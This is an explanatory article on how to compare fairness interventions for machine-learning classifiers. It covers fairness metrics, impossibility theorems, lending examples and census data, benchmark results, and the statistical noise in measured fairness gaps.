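# Comparing fairness interventions in machine learning under one fixed fairness metric

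## The three kinds of fairness intervention and the metrics that judge them

Banks, employers and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. These models learn from past records and can treat groups of people unequally. For instance, a lending model may turn down more women than men among applicants who would have repaid. A fairness intervention, or debiasing method, is any change developers make to a model's data, training or outputs to reduce this unequal treatment. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds of these methods from the past 15 years.

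Researchers sort fairness interventions by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the outputs of a finished model. Measuring whether an intervention worked is harder, because fairness can be measured in many ways. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) catalogues 34 notions of fairness. A method usually has a target metric, the one its designers built or tuned it to improve. To rank several methods, a researcher must score them all on a common metric, and a method whose target is that metric probably has an advantage.

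### Counting right and wrong decisions

A bank might use a model to accept or reject loan applicants. If the bank knew who would repay, it could sort the applicants into four categories. Accepted applicants are true positives (TP) if they would repay and false positives (FP) if they would default. Rejected applicants are false negatives (FN) if they would have repaid and true negatives (TN) if they would have defaulted. Calculating a fairness metric requires counting the applicants in each category separately for each group, where a sensitive attribute such as sex or race defines the groups. Here are invented figures for two groups of 100 applicants each.

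| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay (TP) | 48 | 24 |
| Rejected, would repay (FN) | 12 | 6 |
| Accepted, would default (FP) | 8 | 14 |
| Rejected, would default (TN) | 32 | 56 |
| Base rate, (TP + FN) / all | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate, (TP + FP) / all | 56% | 38% |
| True positive rate (TPR), TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR), FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
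| Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 86% | 63% |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, depends only on the applicants. The rows below it also depend on the model.

Overall accuracy is 80% in both groups here, and equal accuracy can hide a good deal. The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants for their risk of reoffending. According to Islam and colleagues, its accuracy was 67% for black defendants and 69% for white ones. Yet black defendants were twice as likely to get a high-risk label wrongly, and white reoffenders got a low-risk label wrongly almost twice as often as black reoffenders. (In this example the "positive" prediction is the harmful one, so a false positive is a person whom the tool wrongs. In lending it is a person who gets a loan and defaults.)

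### Four metrics

Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for acceptance) and S for the group, a or b. Four metrics recur throughout the literature:

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(Ŷ=1 | S=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=b). It protects each group's chance of getting a loan at all, whatever its base rate.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, S=b). It protects the applicants who would repay, whose chance of a loan then does not depend on their group.
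- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, S=b) for both y=1 and y=0. It also protects against a bank that is more lenient towards one group's defaulters.
- Predictive parity requires equal precision: P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, S=b). It protects the meaning of an acceptance, so that accepted applicants from either group are equally likely to repay.

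Real models rarely meet any of these criteria exactly, so researchers report the gap between groups. For equalised odds, they report the larger of the two gaps. The invented bank has an equalised-odds gap of zero, but its selection rates differ by 18 percentage points and its precision by 23, so whether it counts as fair depends on the metric.

Some authors use a ratio instead of a difference, following the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

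*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds, makes two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank can satisfy it by accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will when the bank has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ between the groups, while equalised odds always allows one.

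The reply depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe an employment bureau whose records count a match as successful if the company hired the applicant, while companies systematically favoured white men for senior posts. A true positive rate calculated from such records measures agreement with the old prejudice. Equal selection rates do not depend on the recorded outcomes in this way. Hardt and colleagues accept this point and advise users of their metrics to choose outcome variables they have reason to trust. The disagreement is therefore partly about data, and equal opportunity is easier to justify when the outcome is loan repayment than when it is past hiring.

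### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing is a pre-processing method, and Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten job applicants. The employer hired four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The method leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training. A person in group s with outcome y gets the weight

w(s, y) = P(Y=y) P(S=s) / P(Y=y, S=s).

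The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would make up if outcome and group were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. Women are half of the applicants and 60% of all applicants got the job, so hired women would be 30% of the data under independence. They are actually 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives each rejected woman a weight of 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and the one rejected man 2. In the weighted data, 60% of the women and 60% of the men got the job. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records. If the learning algorithm cannot handle weights, the developer can duplicate and drop records in the same proportions.

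All this requires the training data, with the sensitive attribute recorded in it. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that an outsider cannot reweigh the data behind a model that a company trained in private.

The method targets demographic parity indirectly. It equalises the selection rates in the training data but doesn't check those of the resulting model. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a model trained on balanced data is likely to make more balanced predictions. In tests from 2018, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found reweighed models on the Pareto frontier (the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and fairness), but these models often still had a substantial gap in selection rates.

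Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, derive a version of the weights for equal opportunity. They conclude that no such scheme exists for equalised odds, because the condition on true positives and the condition on false positives generally require different weights.

### Training under a fairness constraint

In-processing builds the fairness metric into training. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the measure of prediction error that training normally minimises. The penalty grows with the gap between groups, and a multiplier sets how much the gap matters. A larger multiplier shrinks the gap, usually with some loss of accuracy, but the developer cannot know beforehand which multiplier gives which gap.

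Exponentiated gradient, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, works the other way round. The developer states how much violation is tolerable, an allowance known as slack, and the algorithm finds the multipliers. Formally it looks for the most accurate model for which every violation stays within its slack, and it does so by working on the combined quantity

L = error + Σₖ λₖ (violationₖ − slackₖ).

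Each k is one constraint, for example "group A's selection rate must not exceed the overall rate", and λₖ is its multiplier. Training pushes L down while an opposing procedure raises the multipliers to push L up, as in a game between two players. One round goes as follows:

1. The algorithm converts the current multipliers into a cost for accepting and a cost for rejecting each person in the training data. With demographic parity as the target, accepting people from a group with too high a selection rate becomes more expensive, and accepting people from the other group becomes cheaper.
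2. It trains the base model, the ordinary predictor to which the developer applies the intervention, on the data with these costs. In practice this is normal training on weighted examples. If the multipliers grow large enough, some labels flip, so that the base model learns to accept a person whose record is negative.
3. It measures how far the new model violates each constraint, and raises the multipliers of the violated ones by an exponential rule. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) calls this side of the game an auditor, which increases the weight of the most violated constraints.

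The rounds stop when neither side can improve its average result by more than a small tolerance. The result is a collection of models, one per round, and a rule for randomly picking one of them to decide each new applicant's case. Deciding a loan application this way can seem odd. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a variant that searches a grid of multipliers and keeps a single model, though that model may be less accurate or slightly violate the constraint.

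The developer needs to be able to retrain the base model many times and needs the sensitive attribute in the training data, but not at decision time. The algorithm can target demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds. It cannot target predictive parity, because each constraint must refer to a fixed set of people, such as all women or all women who would repay. Predictive parity concerns the people the model accepts, and that set changes with every new model.

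Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing for demographic parity, using weights that depend on both the group and the outcome. Agarwal and colleagues also note that their grid search can reproduce such weights when its target is equalised odds, but they do not say the same of demographic parity. A method's stated target therefore does not always show which metric it will do best on.

### A separate threshold for each group

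Many models produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the bank accepts everyone above some threshold. Post-processing can change the threshold without changing the score. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for several metrics and tried it on US credit scores.

Lowering a group's threshold raises its true positive rate and its false positive rate together. If one plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical, every possible threshold is a point on a curve, called the ROC curve, and each group has its own. For demographic parity the developer picks the thresholds at which equal fractions of the groups qualify. For equal opportunity the steps are:

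1. Choose a true positive rate, say 80%.
2. Find on each group's curve the threshold that gives this rate.
3. Add up what the resulting mistakes would cost the bank, and repeat with other rates until the cost is as low as possible.

Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because both groups must be at the same point on the plot, and their curves may cross only at the useless ends, where the bank accepts everybody or nobody. The bank can solve this by giving a group two thresholds, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random for those in between. Randomising can reach points below a group's curve, so the developer can bring the better-predicted group down to a point that the other group can also reach. The best available result is therefore the lower of the two curves at each false positive rate. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage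 of the metric, because the lender is worse off when it predicts one group badly and so has a reason to collect better data on that group. A critic might answer that, until the lender does so, the rule works by making decisions about one group worse.

To set this method's thresholds, the developer needs only scores, groups and true outcomes for a sample of people, not the features or the training code. But the bank must know every new applicant's group and treat equal scores differently because of it. Defrance and colleagues note the privacy concerns and consider access to group membership often infeasible in practice. Agarwal and colleagues also object that adjusting a finished model does not guarantee the most accurate fair one. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible, the adjusted predictor is close to the best among those that satisfy equalised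 odds. Later versions of the method also allow some slack in the fairness constraint.

### Why the metrics cannot all hold

Two results from 2016 and 2017 show that in almost every realistic case, no model can satisfy all of the metrics, so one must choose among them.

The argument about COMPAS prompted both. The news organisation ProPublica had shown that the tool's error rates differed by race. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for black and white defendants, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. For any group with base rate p, the counts in the table of decisions obey

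FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants reoffended against 39% of white defendants, so an instrument with predictive parity (equal precision) had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal true positive rates, or both. A developer can choose which rates differ, but equalising one can worsen another. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while holding precision at the level observed for white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend.

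Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition, calibration within groups, requires that in each group, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% turn out positive. The other two, the balance conditions, require that truly positive people get the same average score in both groups, and that truly negative people do too.

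The proof is short. Let y be the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

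Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds for a simpler reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their selection rates differ, unless the model accepts good and bad risks at the same rate and so predicts nothing. Even perfect prediction doesn't remove this conflict, because the selection rates would then equal the base rates. In the invented bank, raising Group B's selection rate to Group A's would mean accepting 18 more people from Group B. Only six of the people the bank rejected from that group would repay, so at least 12 of the 18 would default, and Group B's false positive rate would rise from 20% to at least 37%.

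Some pairs of metrics are compatible. A model can satisfy predictive parity and equal opportunity together if the bank tolerates unequal false positive rates. The impossibility results exclude particular combinations of metrics for a given population. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that neither randomised decisions nor post-processing gets around these results, but that the results assume fixed base rates. The paper drops this assumption and lets people change their behaviour in response to the classifier. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) instead generalises the results and proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. Approximate fairness remains possible, but it reduces predictive power more when the base rates are further apart.

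### Methods with different targets

These results matter more for comparisons because fairness methods have different targets. Of the ten methods that Defrance and colleagues tested in 2024, seven could aim at equal selection rates and only two at equal precision. Two of the pre-processing methods had no listed target. They argue that a method that can optimise a given definition will likely have an advantage on it over one that cannot, so methods are comparable only on the definitions they share. The shared definitions are not always obvious, because a method may pursue demographic parity by changing only the data, while the researcher measures it on the output.

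Scoring each method on its own target does not make the methods comparable, because a two-point gap in selection rates and a two-point gap in true positive rates are different quantities, and neither converts into the other. Scoring every method on one metric lets a researcher rank them, but *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single metric can obscure the trade-off practitioners most need to see. If a study reports several metrics, the ranking may change from one metric to another. Researchers therefore still have to decide which metric to use when comparing methods with different targets.

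## How a method's own metric flatters it: a lending example and a test on census data

The choice of metric can reverse a ranking of interventions, and head counts from a fictional example show why. A bank has 1,000 applicants from Group A, of whom 600 would repay, and 1,000 from Group B, of whom 300 would. It starts with an ordinary model and tries three interventions, each targeting a different metric.

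| Model | Group A: accepted repayers / defaulters | Group B: accepted repayers / defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 500 / 100 | 200 / 50 |
| Pre-processing for demographic parity | 410 / 40 | 270 / 160 |
| In-processing for equal opportunity | 480 / 84 | 240 / 112 |
| Post-processing for equalised odds | 450 / 60 | 225 / 105 |

These counts give the following scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Selection gap | TPR gap | Equalised-odds violation |
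|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 82.5% | 0.35 | 0.167 | 0.179 |
| Pre-processing for demographic parity | 79.0% | 0.02 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| In-processing for equal opportunity | 81.2% | 0.212 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Post-processing for equalised odds | 80.5% | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

All three developers can truthfully claim success. The first cut the selection gap from 35 points to 2, the second closed the gap in true positive rates, and the third removed the equalised-odds violation. Each lost 1.3 to 3.5 points of accuracy. These results can't be used to rank the methods, because each developer measured fairness with a different metric.

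Measured by equalised odds, post-processing ranks first, in-processing second, and pre-processing last, behind the model with no intervention. On demographic parity, the pre-processed model scores best by a wide margin, and in-processing is the weakest of the three interventions.

Pre-processing also reverses the direction of the TPR gap, which an absolute difference hides. The original model accepts 83% of Group A's repayers and 67% of Group B's, while the pre-processed model accepts 68% and 90%. Ninety people in Group A who would have repaid lose their loans, and 110 more defaulters in Group B get loans.

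Reweighing the training data would push a model in this direction. Of all 2,000 applicants, 45% would repay, and the groups are equally large, so the formula for the weights gives 0.75 to each repayer in Group A and 1.375 to each defaulter there. In Group B each repayer gets 1.5 and each defaulter 0.786. In the weighted data both groups have a base rate of 45%. A model trained on these data learns that Group B is a better risk than it is and Group A a worse one, and its acceptances follow, at 45% and 43%. (A real reweighed model might stop well short of this.)

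### Why equal error rates leave a selection gap

The post-processed model treats repayers alike in both groups and defaulters alike in both groups, yet it still accepts 51% of Group A and 33% of Group B. The size of this remaining gap follows from the base rates. Under equalised odds the two groups share one TPR and one FPR, so subtracting one selection rate, p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, from the other leaves

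selection gap = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

Here that is 0.3 × (0.75 − 0.15) = 0.18. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) derives this product in its proof that demographic parity and equalised odds conflict.

The second factor measures how well the model separates repayers from defaulters, so among models that satisfy equalised odds, better ones have larger selection gaps. With perfect prediction, the gap would be the full 0.3. To match the pre-processed model's gap of 0.02 while keeping equalised odds, the bank would need TPR − FPR to be about 0.067. The most accurate model that meets both conditions accepts 6.7% of repayers and no defaulters. It classifies 58% of applicants correctly, compared with 55% for a bank that rejects everybody.

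When the error rates differ between the groups, the selection gap has two further parts:

selection gap = (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B) + p_A(TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B).

For the original model these come to 0.179 + 0.100 + 0.071 = 0.35. About half of its selection gap comes from the difference in base rates, and the other half from the model's greater leniency towards Group A. For the pre-processed model the sum is 0.201 − 0.130 − 0.051 = 0.02. The part due to base rates is slightly larger, but the model offsets it by being stricter with Group A among both repayers and defaulters, which violates equalised odds.

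Bargh and colleagues construct a mortgage example in which a bank preselects applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. One of their models accepts 30% of each group and 70% of the repayers in each, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. However, it accepts 10% of the experienced workers who would default and 26% of the young workers who would. A comparison based only on selection rates and true positive rates would not show this difference.

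Bargh and colleagues are concerned with public bodies. In its framework for assessing discrimination, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for selection rates to be compared when an organisation uses profiling to preselect people for investigation. The researchers want officials to check whether base rates differ before relying on this comparison. This is difficult because a base rate depends on true outcomes, which the officials may not know.

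### The same models judged on predictive parity

None of the three interventions targeted predictive parity. Precision is easiest to follow here as the number of accepted repayers per accepted defaulter, which equals p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR for a group with base rate p. The original model accepts 5 repayers per defaulter in Group A and 4 in Group B, for precisions of 83% and 80% and a gap of only 0.03. The gap is small because the model is stricter with Group B, where TPR/FPR is 9.3 compared with 3.3 in Group A, and this offsets Group B's lower base rate.

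Equalised odds rules out the extra strictness. After post-processing, both groups have a TPR/FPR ratio of 5, so the gap in precision comes entirely from the difference in base rates. The bank now accepts 7.5 repayers per defaulter in Group A and 2.1 in Group B, which gives precisions of 88% and 68% and widens the gap from 0.03 to 0.20. The gap is 0.17 for the in-processed model and 0.28 for the pre-processed one.

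On predictive parity, the model with no intervention is the best of the four, and the full ranking is the exact reverse of the one on demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that some such conflict is unavoidable when base rates are unequal. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible, but *Fairness Metrics* (2020) warns that satisfying both may require a large difference in false positive rates. If the bank wanted a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 80% in both groups, it would have to approve loans for 30% of Group A's defaulters and 9% of Group B's.

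A company that wanted its model to look fair could exploit this by trying one metric after another until the model looked fair, then reporting only that metric. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, call this inter-metric fairness hacking, after "p-hacking", the search through data and statistical tests for a significant result. For a related trick, in which the investigator keeps one metric and adds or drops sensitive attributes, they recommend the remedies scientists already use against p-hacking, such as correcting for the number of tests. They consider the countermeasures against switching metrics to be at a very early stage.

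Unlike the dishonest company, researchers who design a method for demographic parity and test it on that metric chose the metric beforehand and for a reason. But a reader comparing their paper with one on equalised odds faces the same difficulty as the company's customer, because each paper reports the metric on which its method does well.

### A logistic regression on census data

Agrawal and colleagues ran a real test of this kind in 2020. They used Adult, a standard US census data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A larger share of men than women do, so the base rates differ. The base model was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability, and the common metric was predictive parity.

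They compared three debiasers, starting with reweighing. The second was a version of post-processing for equalised odds that works on finished decisions instead of scores. It reverses some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and the original decision. The third, their own method, NLinProg, also reverses decisions. For each group, it sets the probability of turning a rejection into an acceptance and the probability of the opposite. It searches for the four probabilities that keep accuracy as high as possible while satisfying whichever fairness metric the developer picks, which can be predictive parity.

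The equalised-odds debiaser made predictive parity worse than no intervention did, and reweighing barely changed it. The debiaser that targets predictive parity improved it but reduced accuracy. The equalised-odds result is consistent with the lending example. Reweighing did less damage than in the example, perhaps because it changed the model less. The test used one model on one data set, so it illustrates the effect of a mismatched target but doesn't measure how common the effect is.

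A result for random forests (models that combine the votes of many decision trees) may contradict it, depending on what one abbreviation means. Agrawal and colleagues report that, on Adult, the equalised-odds debiaser improved a random forest's fairness on a metric abbreviated PP. They define PP as predictive parity, but when discussing one figure they use it for the rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity compares. If PP means the rate of positive predictions here, there is no contradiction. In the lending example too, post-processing for equalised odds roughly halved the selection gap while widening the gap in precision.

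They also varied how strongly NLinProg acted and measured its effect on two metrics. On German Credit, a standard set of loan records, they set it to equalize false omission rates, the share of rejected people who would have turned out positive. Beyond a certain point, equalizing these rates made the false positive rates less equal. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, they set it to equalize both false positive and false negative rates, and with some base models both metrics improved. Whether a method's own metric can improve alongside another therefore depends on the pair of metrics, the data and the base model.

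### Nine experiments with repeated splits

A method can also look fairer than it is when it is tested on too little unseen data, a problem that interested Agrawal and colleagues at least as much as testing a method on its own metric. A debiaser sets its weights or probabilities on the training data, and the gap it closes there may reappear among new people. Friedler and colleagues had already noticed in a 2018 benchmark that fairness scores change with how the data is split into training and test sets, but had not explained why.

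Agrawal and colleagues ran nine experiments with random forests, each on a different data set and with its own fairness metric. For each they cut the data into ten parts, tested on every part in turn after training on the other nine, and repeated the whole procedure ten times, which makes 100 train-test splits. Their fairness score divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's, so that 1 means perfect equality. These are the averages:

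| Data set | Rate compared | No debiasing | Equalised odds | NLinProg | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | "PP" | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Communities and Crime | False positive | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| COMPAS | False positive | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Framingham Heart Study | False omission | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| German Credit | False omission | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
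| Loan Defaults | False omission | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Medical Expenditure | False omission | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Portuguese Bank Marketing | False omission | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Student Performance | False negative | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Of the 27 combinations of data set and debiaser, 14 were less fair than the model with no debiasing, 7 were fairer, and 6 were equally fair to two decimal places. Many of the losses in fairness are tiny. For example, the equalised-odds debiaser's drop from 0.84 to 0.83 on German Credit is smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. Others are too large to dismiss, such as on Loan Defaults, where NLinProg lowered fairness from 0.94 to 0.79 and accuracy from 81% to 51%.

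Mismatched targets explain part of this. Five of the nine experiments compared false omission rates, which neither reweighing nor the equalised-odds method tries to equalise. But equalised odds does cover false positive and false negative rates, so the experiments on Communities and Crime, COMPAS and Student Performance tested the equalised-odds debiaser on its own target. Even there, it did not reliably improve fairness on unseen people. It improved fairness slightly on COMPAS, made no difference on Student Performance, and on Communities and Crime lowered the ratio from 0.53 to 0.40 while accuracy fell from 95% to 74%.

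Results from a single split of the data can be very misleading. Agrawal and colleagues ran an earlier experiment 100 times with different random seeds, training a linear model on COMPAS under a fairness constraint. Accuracy hardly changed, but the gap in false positive rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, so a single run could have suggested either almost perfect fairness or considerable bias. Even on Adult, which has about 50,000 records, they could clearly distinguish the debiasers only after repeating the ten-part procedure several times.

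To find where the variation came from, they simulated data, trained each model on 10,000 records and scored it on 30 fresh test sets of 1,000 records each. Retraining the model each time added very little variation compared with changing the test set. The debiased models' scores varied more than the ordinary model's, and their variation was larger than the typical difference between debiasers.

### Small groups and noisy gaps

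A theorem in the same paper explains why fairness scores vary so much more than accuracy. It concerns a finished model and a test set of m people, a share π of whom belong to the first group. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be the variances, within the two groups, of whatever the metric averages (for selection rates, a 1 for each acceptance and a 0 for each rejection). For a plain difference between the groups and a large test set, the result amounts to

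variance of the measured gap ≈ (1/m) × [σ₁²/π + σ₂²/(1 − π)].

The variance of overall accuracy multiplies each group's variance by the group's share, while the variance of the gap divides by it, because a small group has little influence on the overall average but supplies one whole side of a comparison between groups. If the two groups are equally large and equally variable, the bracket comes to 4σ². If one group is instead 5% of the population, it comes to about 21σ². The variance is then about five times as large, and the typical error, its square root, is more than twice as large.

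True positive rates are measured on even fewer people, because only the truly positive members of each group count. Suppose the bank in the lending example holds back a tenth of its applicants as a test set of 200 people, including 60 repayers from Group A and 30 from Group B. If a model truly accepts 80% of the repayers in both groups, the measured gap between the groups will have a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for overall accuracy. About one test in twenty would show a gap above 0.175 even though the true gap is zero. The original model's actual gap was 0.167, so a test set of this size could easily make a model with that gap look fairer than a model with no gap.

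Later work turns this into advice on how large a group must be to show a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object to the usual practice of calling a model unfair when its selection gap passes a fixed threshold, because it treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They calculate a confidence interval for the gap, or a Bayesian estimate when groups are small. If a model rejects 30% of the population, 6 rejections in a group of 10 are enough for a significant disparity. If it rejects half, 9 of the 10 must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 of them for the disparity to be significant.

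Comparing two methods is even more uncertain, because both scores are noisy. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, compared an in-processing method with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing on German Credit. The in-processing method looked better on both measures, with an accuracy of 0.73 against 0.71 and a gap in true positive rates of 0.05 against 0.11. But Barrainkua and colleagues estimated only a 0.305 probability that it was actually better on both. In a second pair, built on linear models, the apparent lead was larger, with an accuracy of 0.69 against 0.61 and a gap of 0.05 against 0.15. Yet the leading method had a 0.23 probability of being better on both and a 0.22 probability of being worse on both. When they split the same data in 10,000 different ways, the post-processing method gave the least stable results of all the methods they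 tried.

Agrawal and colleagues' theorem covers how accurately a test set measures a fixed model's fairness, but not how much of the fairness achieved in training will carry over to new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied that second question with neural networks, including some trained on COMPAS with a penalty on the selection gap. The networks were less fair on unseen defendants than on the training data, and the shortfall was largest when training data were scarce. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties reduced the shortfall slightly and others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

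For demographic parity, the upper limits that Laakom and colleagues prove for this shortfall also depend on the sizes of the two groups. For equalised odds, they depend on the smallest of the four cells formed by dividing each group by true outcome. In the lending example, that cell is Group B's 300 repayers.

Laakom and colleagues then tried a simple remedy, drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and sex as the sensitive attribute, this cut one method's selection gap on unseen data from 0.026 to 0.003 and another's from 0.098 to 0.008. A third method's gap fell only from 0.136 to 0.126, so the tenfold improvement they emphasise depends on the method. With only 250 records, the gains for the first two methods were much smaller.

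### Partial debiasing

Agrawal and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to apply less of the intervention. For reweighing they replace each weight w with

(1 − α) × 1 + α × w,

where α runs from 0 (no debiasing) to 1 (the full method). At α = 0.5 a repayer in the lending example's Group B would count 1.25 times instead of 1.5. For the two post-processing methods they multiply the probabilities of reversing a decision by α.

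In 12 of the 27 combinations, partial debiasing was fairer than full debiasing, although one would expect fairness to improve steadily and accuracy to fall as α rises. Agrawal and colleagues see this as an example of the bias-variance trade-off. The full correction depends on estimates from small groups, and a weaker correction passes less of the error in those estimates on to the final model.

The lending example suggests a second explanation, which does not depend on sampling error. Full pre-processing for demographic parity moved the TPR gap from 0.167 in Group A's favour to 0.217 in Group B's favour. If the gap changes smoothly with α, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, and if the change is proportional to α, it does so at about α = 0.43. A half-strength intervention can therefore do better than a full one on a metric it did not target, because the full one overshoots. The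 count of 12 is consistent with either explanation. Both probably contribute, since in many of the nine experiments the debiaser was evaluated on a metric other than its target.

Either way the developer must choose α, and Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this when several objectives compete. They warn against calculating the trade-off at many settings and picking the best, because this involves many hidden comparisons. If the developer chooses on the test data, part of the best setting's score will be due to who happened to be in the sample, and only testing on a further set of unseen people can show how much.

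## When fairness metrics agree: the first shared benchmark of fair classifiers

In the lending example, changing the metric reversed the ranking of the interventions. Such reversals might be rare on real data if a model that improves on one metric usually improves on the others. A researcher could then pick almost any common metric. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018; final version 2019) reported evidence of such agreement from a shared benchmark of fair classifiers.

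### The same data, splits and measures for every method

Before this benchmark, readers could hardly compare one paper's results with another's. Researchers often prepared the data within the code for their own method, so two papers could use the same census records and still train on different data. Many also reported only one or two measures.

Friedler and colleagues separated these steps. Their software prepares each data set and splits it at random ten times, with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. It runs every method on the same splits and calculates all the measures for each run. The preparation could not be identical for every method, because some accept only numbers and some can handle only two groups. The researchers therefore made several versions of each data set, such as one with all the recorded racial categories and one with only "White" and "not White".

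One fair method, when combined with a support vector machine (a model that separates two classes by the widest possible margin), was consistently more accurate when the data divided people into two groups rather than several. If a study tested this method on one version of the data and another method on the other version, part of any difference in their accuracy would come from the data.

The benchmark used five data sets:

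| Data set | People | Outcome to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 118 | Promotion of firefighters after an exam, from a US Supreme Court case |
| Adult | About 30,000 | Income above $50,000 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk |
| ProPublica recidivism | 6,167 | Rearrest within two years |
| ProPublica violent recidivism | 4,010 | Rearrest for a violent crime |

It compared ordinary support vector machines, decision trees, naive Bayes models and logistic regressions with four fair methods, known by their designers' names:

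- Calders-Verwer (2010) trains a separate naive Bayes model, a simple probability model, for each group. It then adjusts the models' probabilities step by step to reduce the gap in selection rates.
- Feldman (2015) is a pre-processing method. It changes each feature so that its values have the same distribution in every group, and leaves the recorded outcomes alone.
- Kamishima (2012) adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression.
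- Zafar (2017) trains a model under a limit on the covariance between a person's group and the model's output.

All four are designed to make the decision independent of the group, which is the idea behind demographic parity. None is designed for equal opportunity or equalised odds. Friedler and colleagues described Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method in their review of the field but ran no post-processing methods.

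### Two groups of measures

The benchmark scored every model on selection rates (as a ratio and as a difference), on accuracy and error rates within each group, and on calibration, meaning here the share of truly positive people among those the model accepted or rejected. Friedler and colleagues found that most of these measures formed two strongly correlated clusters, one based on selection rates and the other on error rates. Surprisingly, the share of truly positive people among the rejected correlated with the selection-rate measures. They concluded that a technique optimised for one measure often performs well on another.

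From this they derived a minimal set of measures, made up of "class-sensitive error rates" and either the ratio or the difference of selection rates. They also asked researchers to introduce a new measure only if it behaves fundamentally differently from the existing ones. Their advice is more cautious than the claim about correlation, because researchers can drop duplicate measures but still need one from each group. It therefore doesn't support ranking methods on a single metric.

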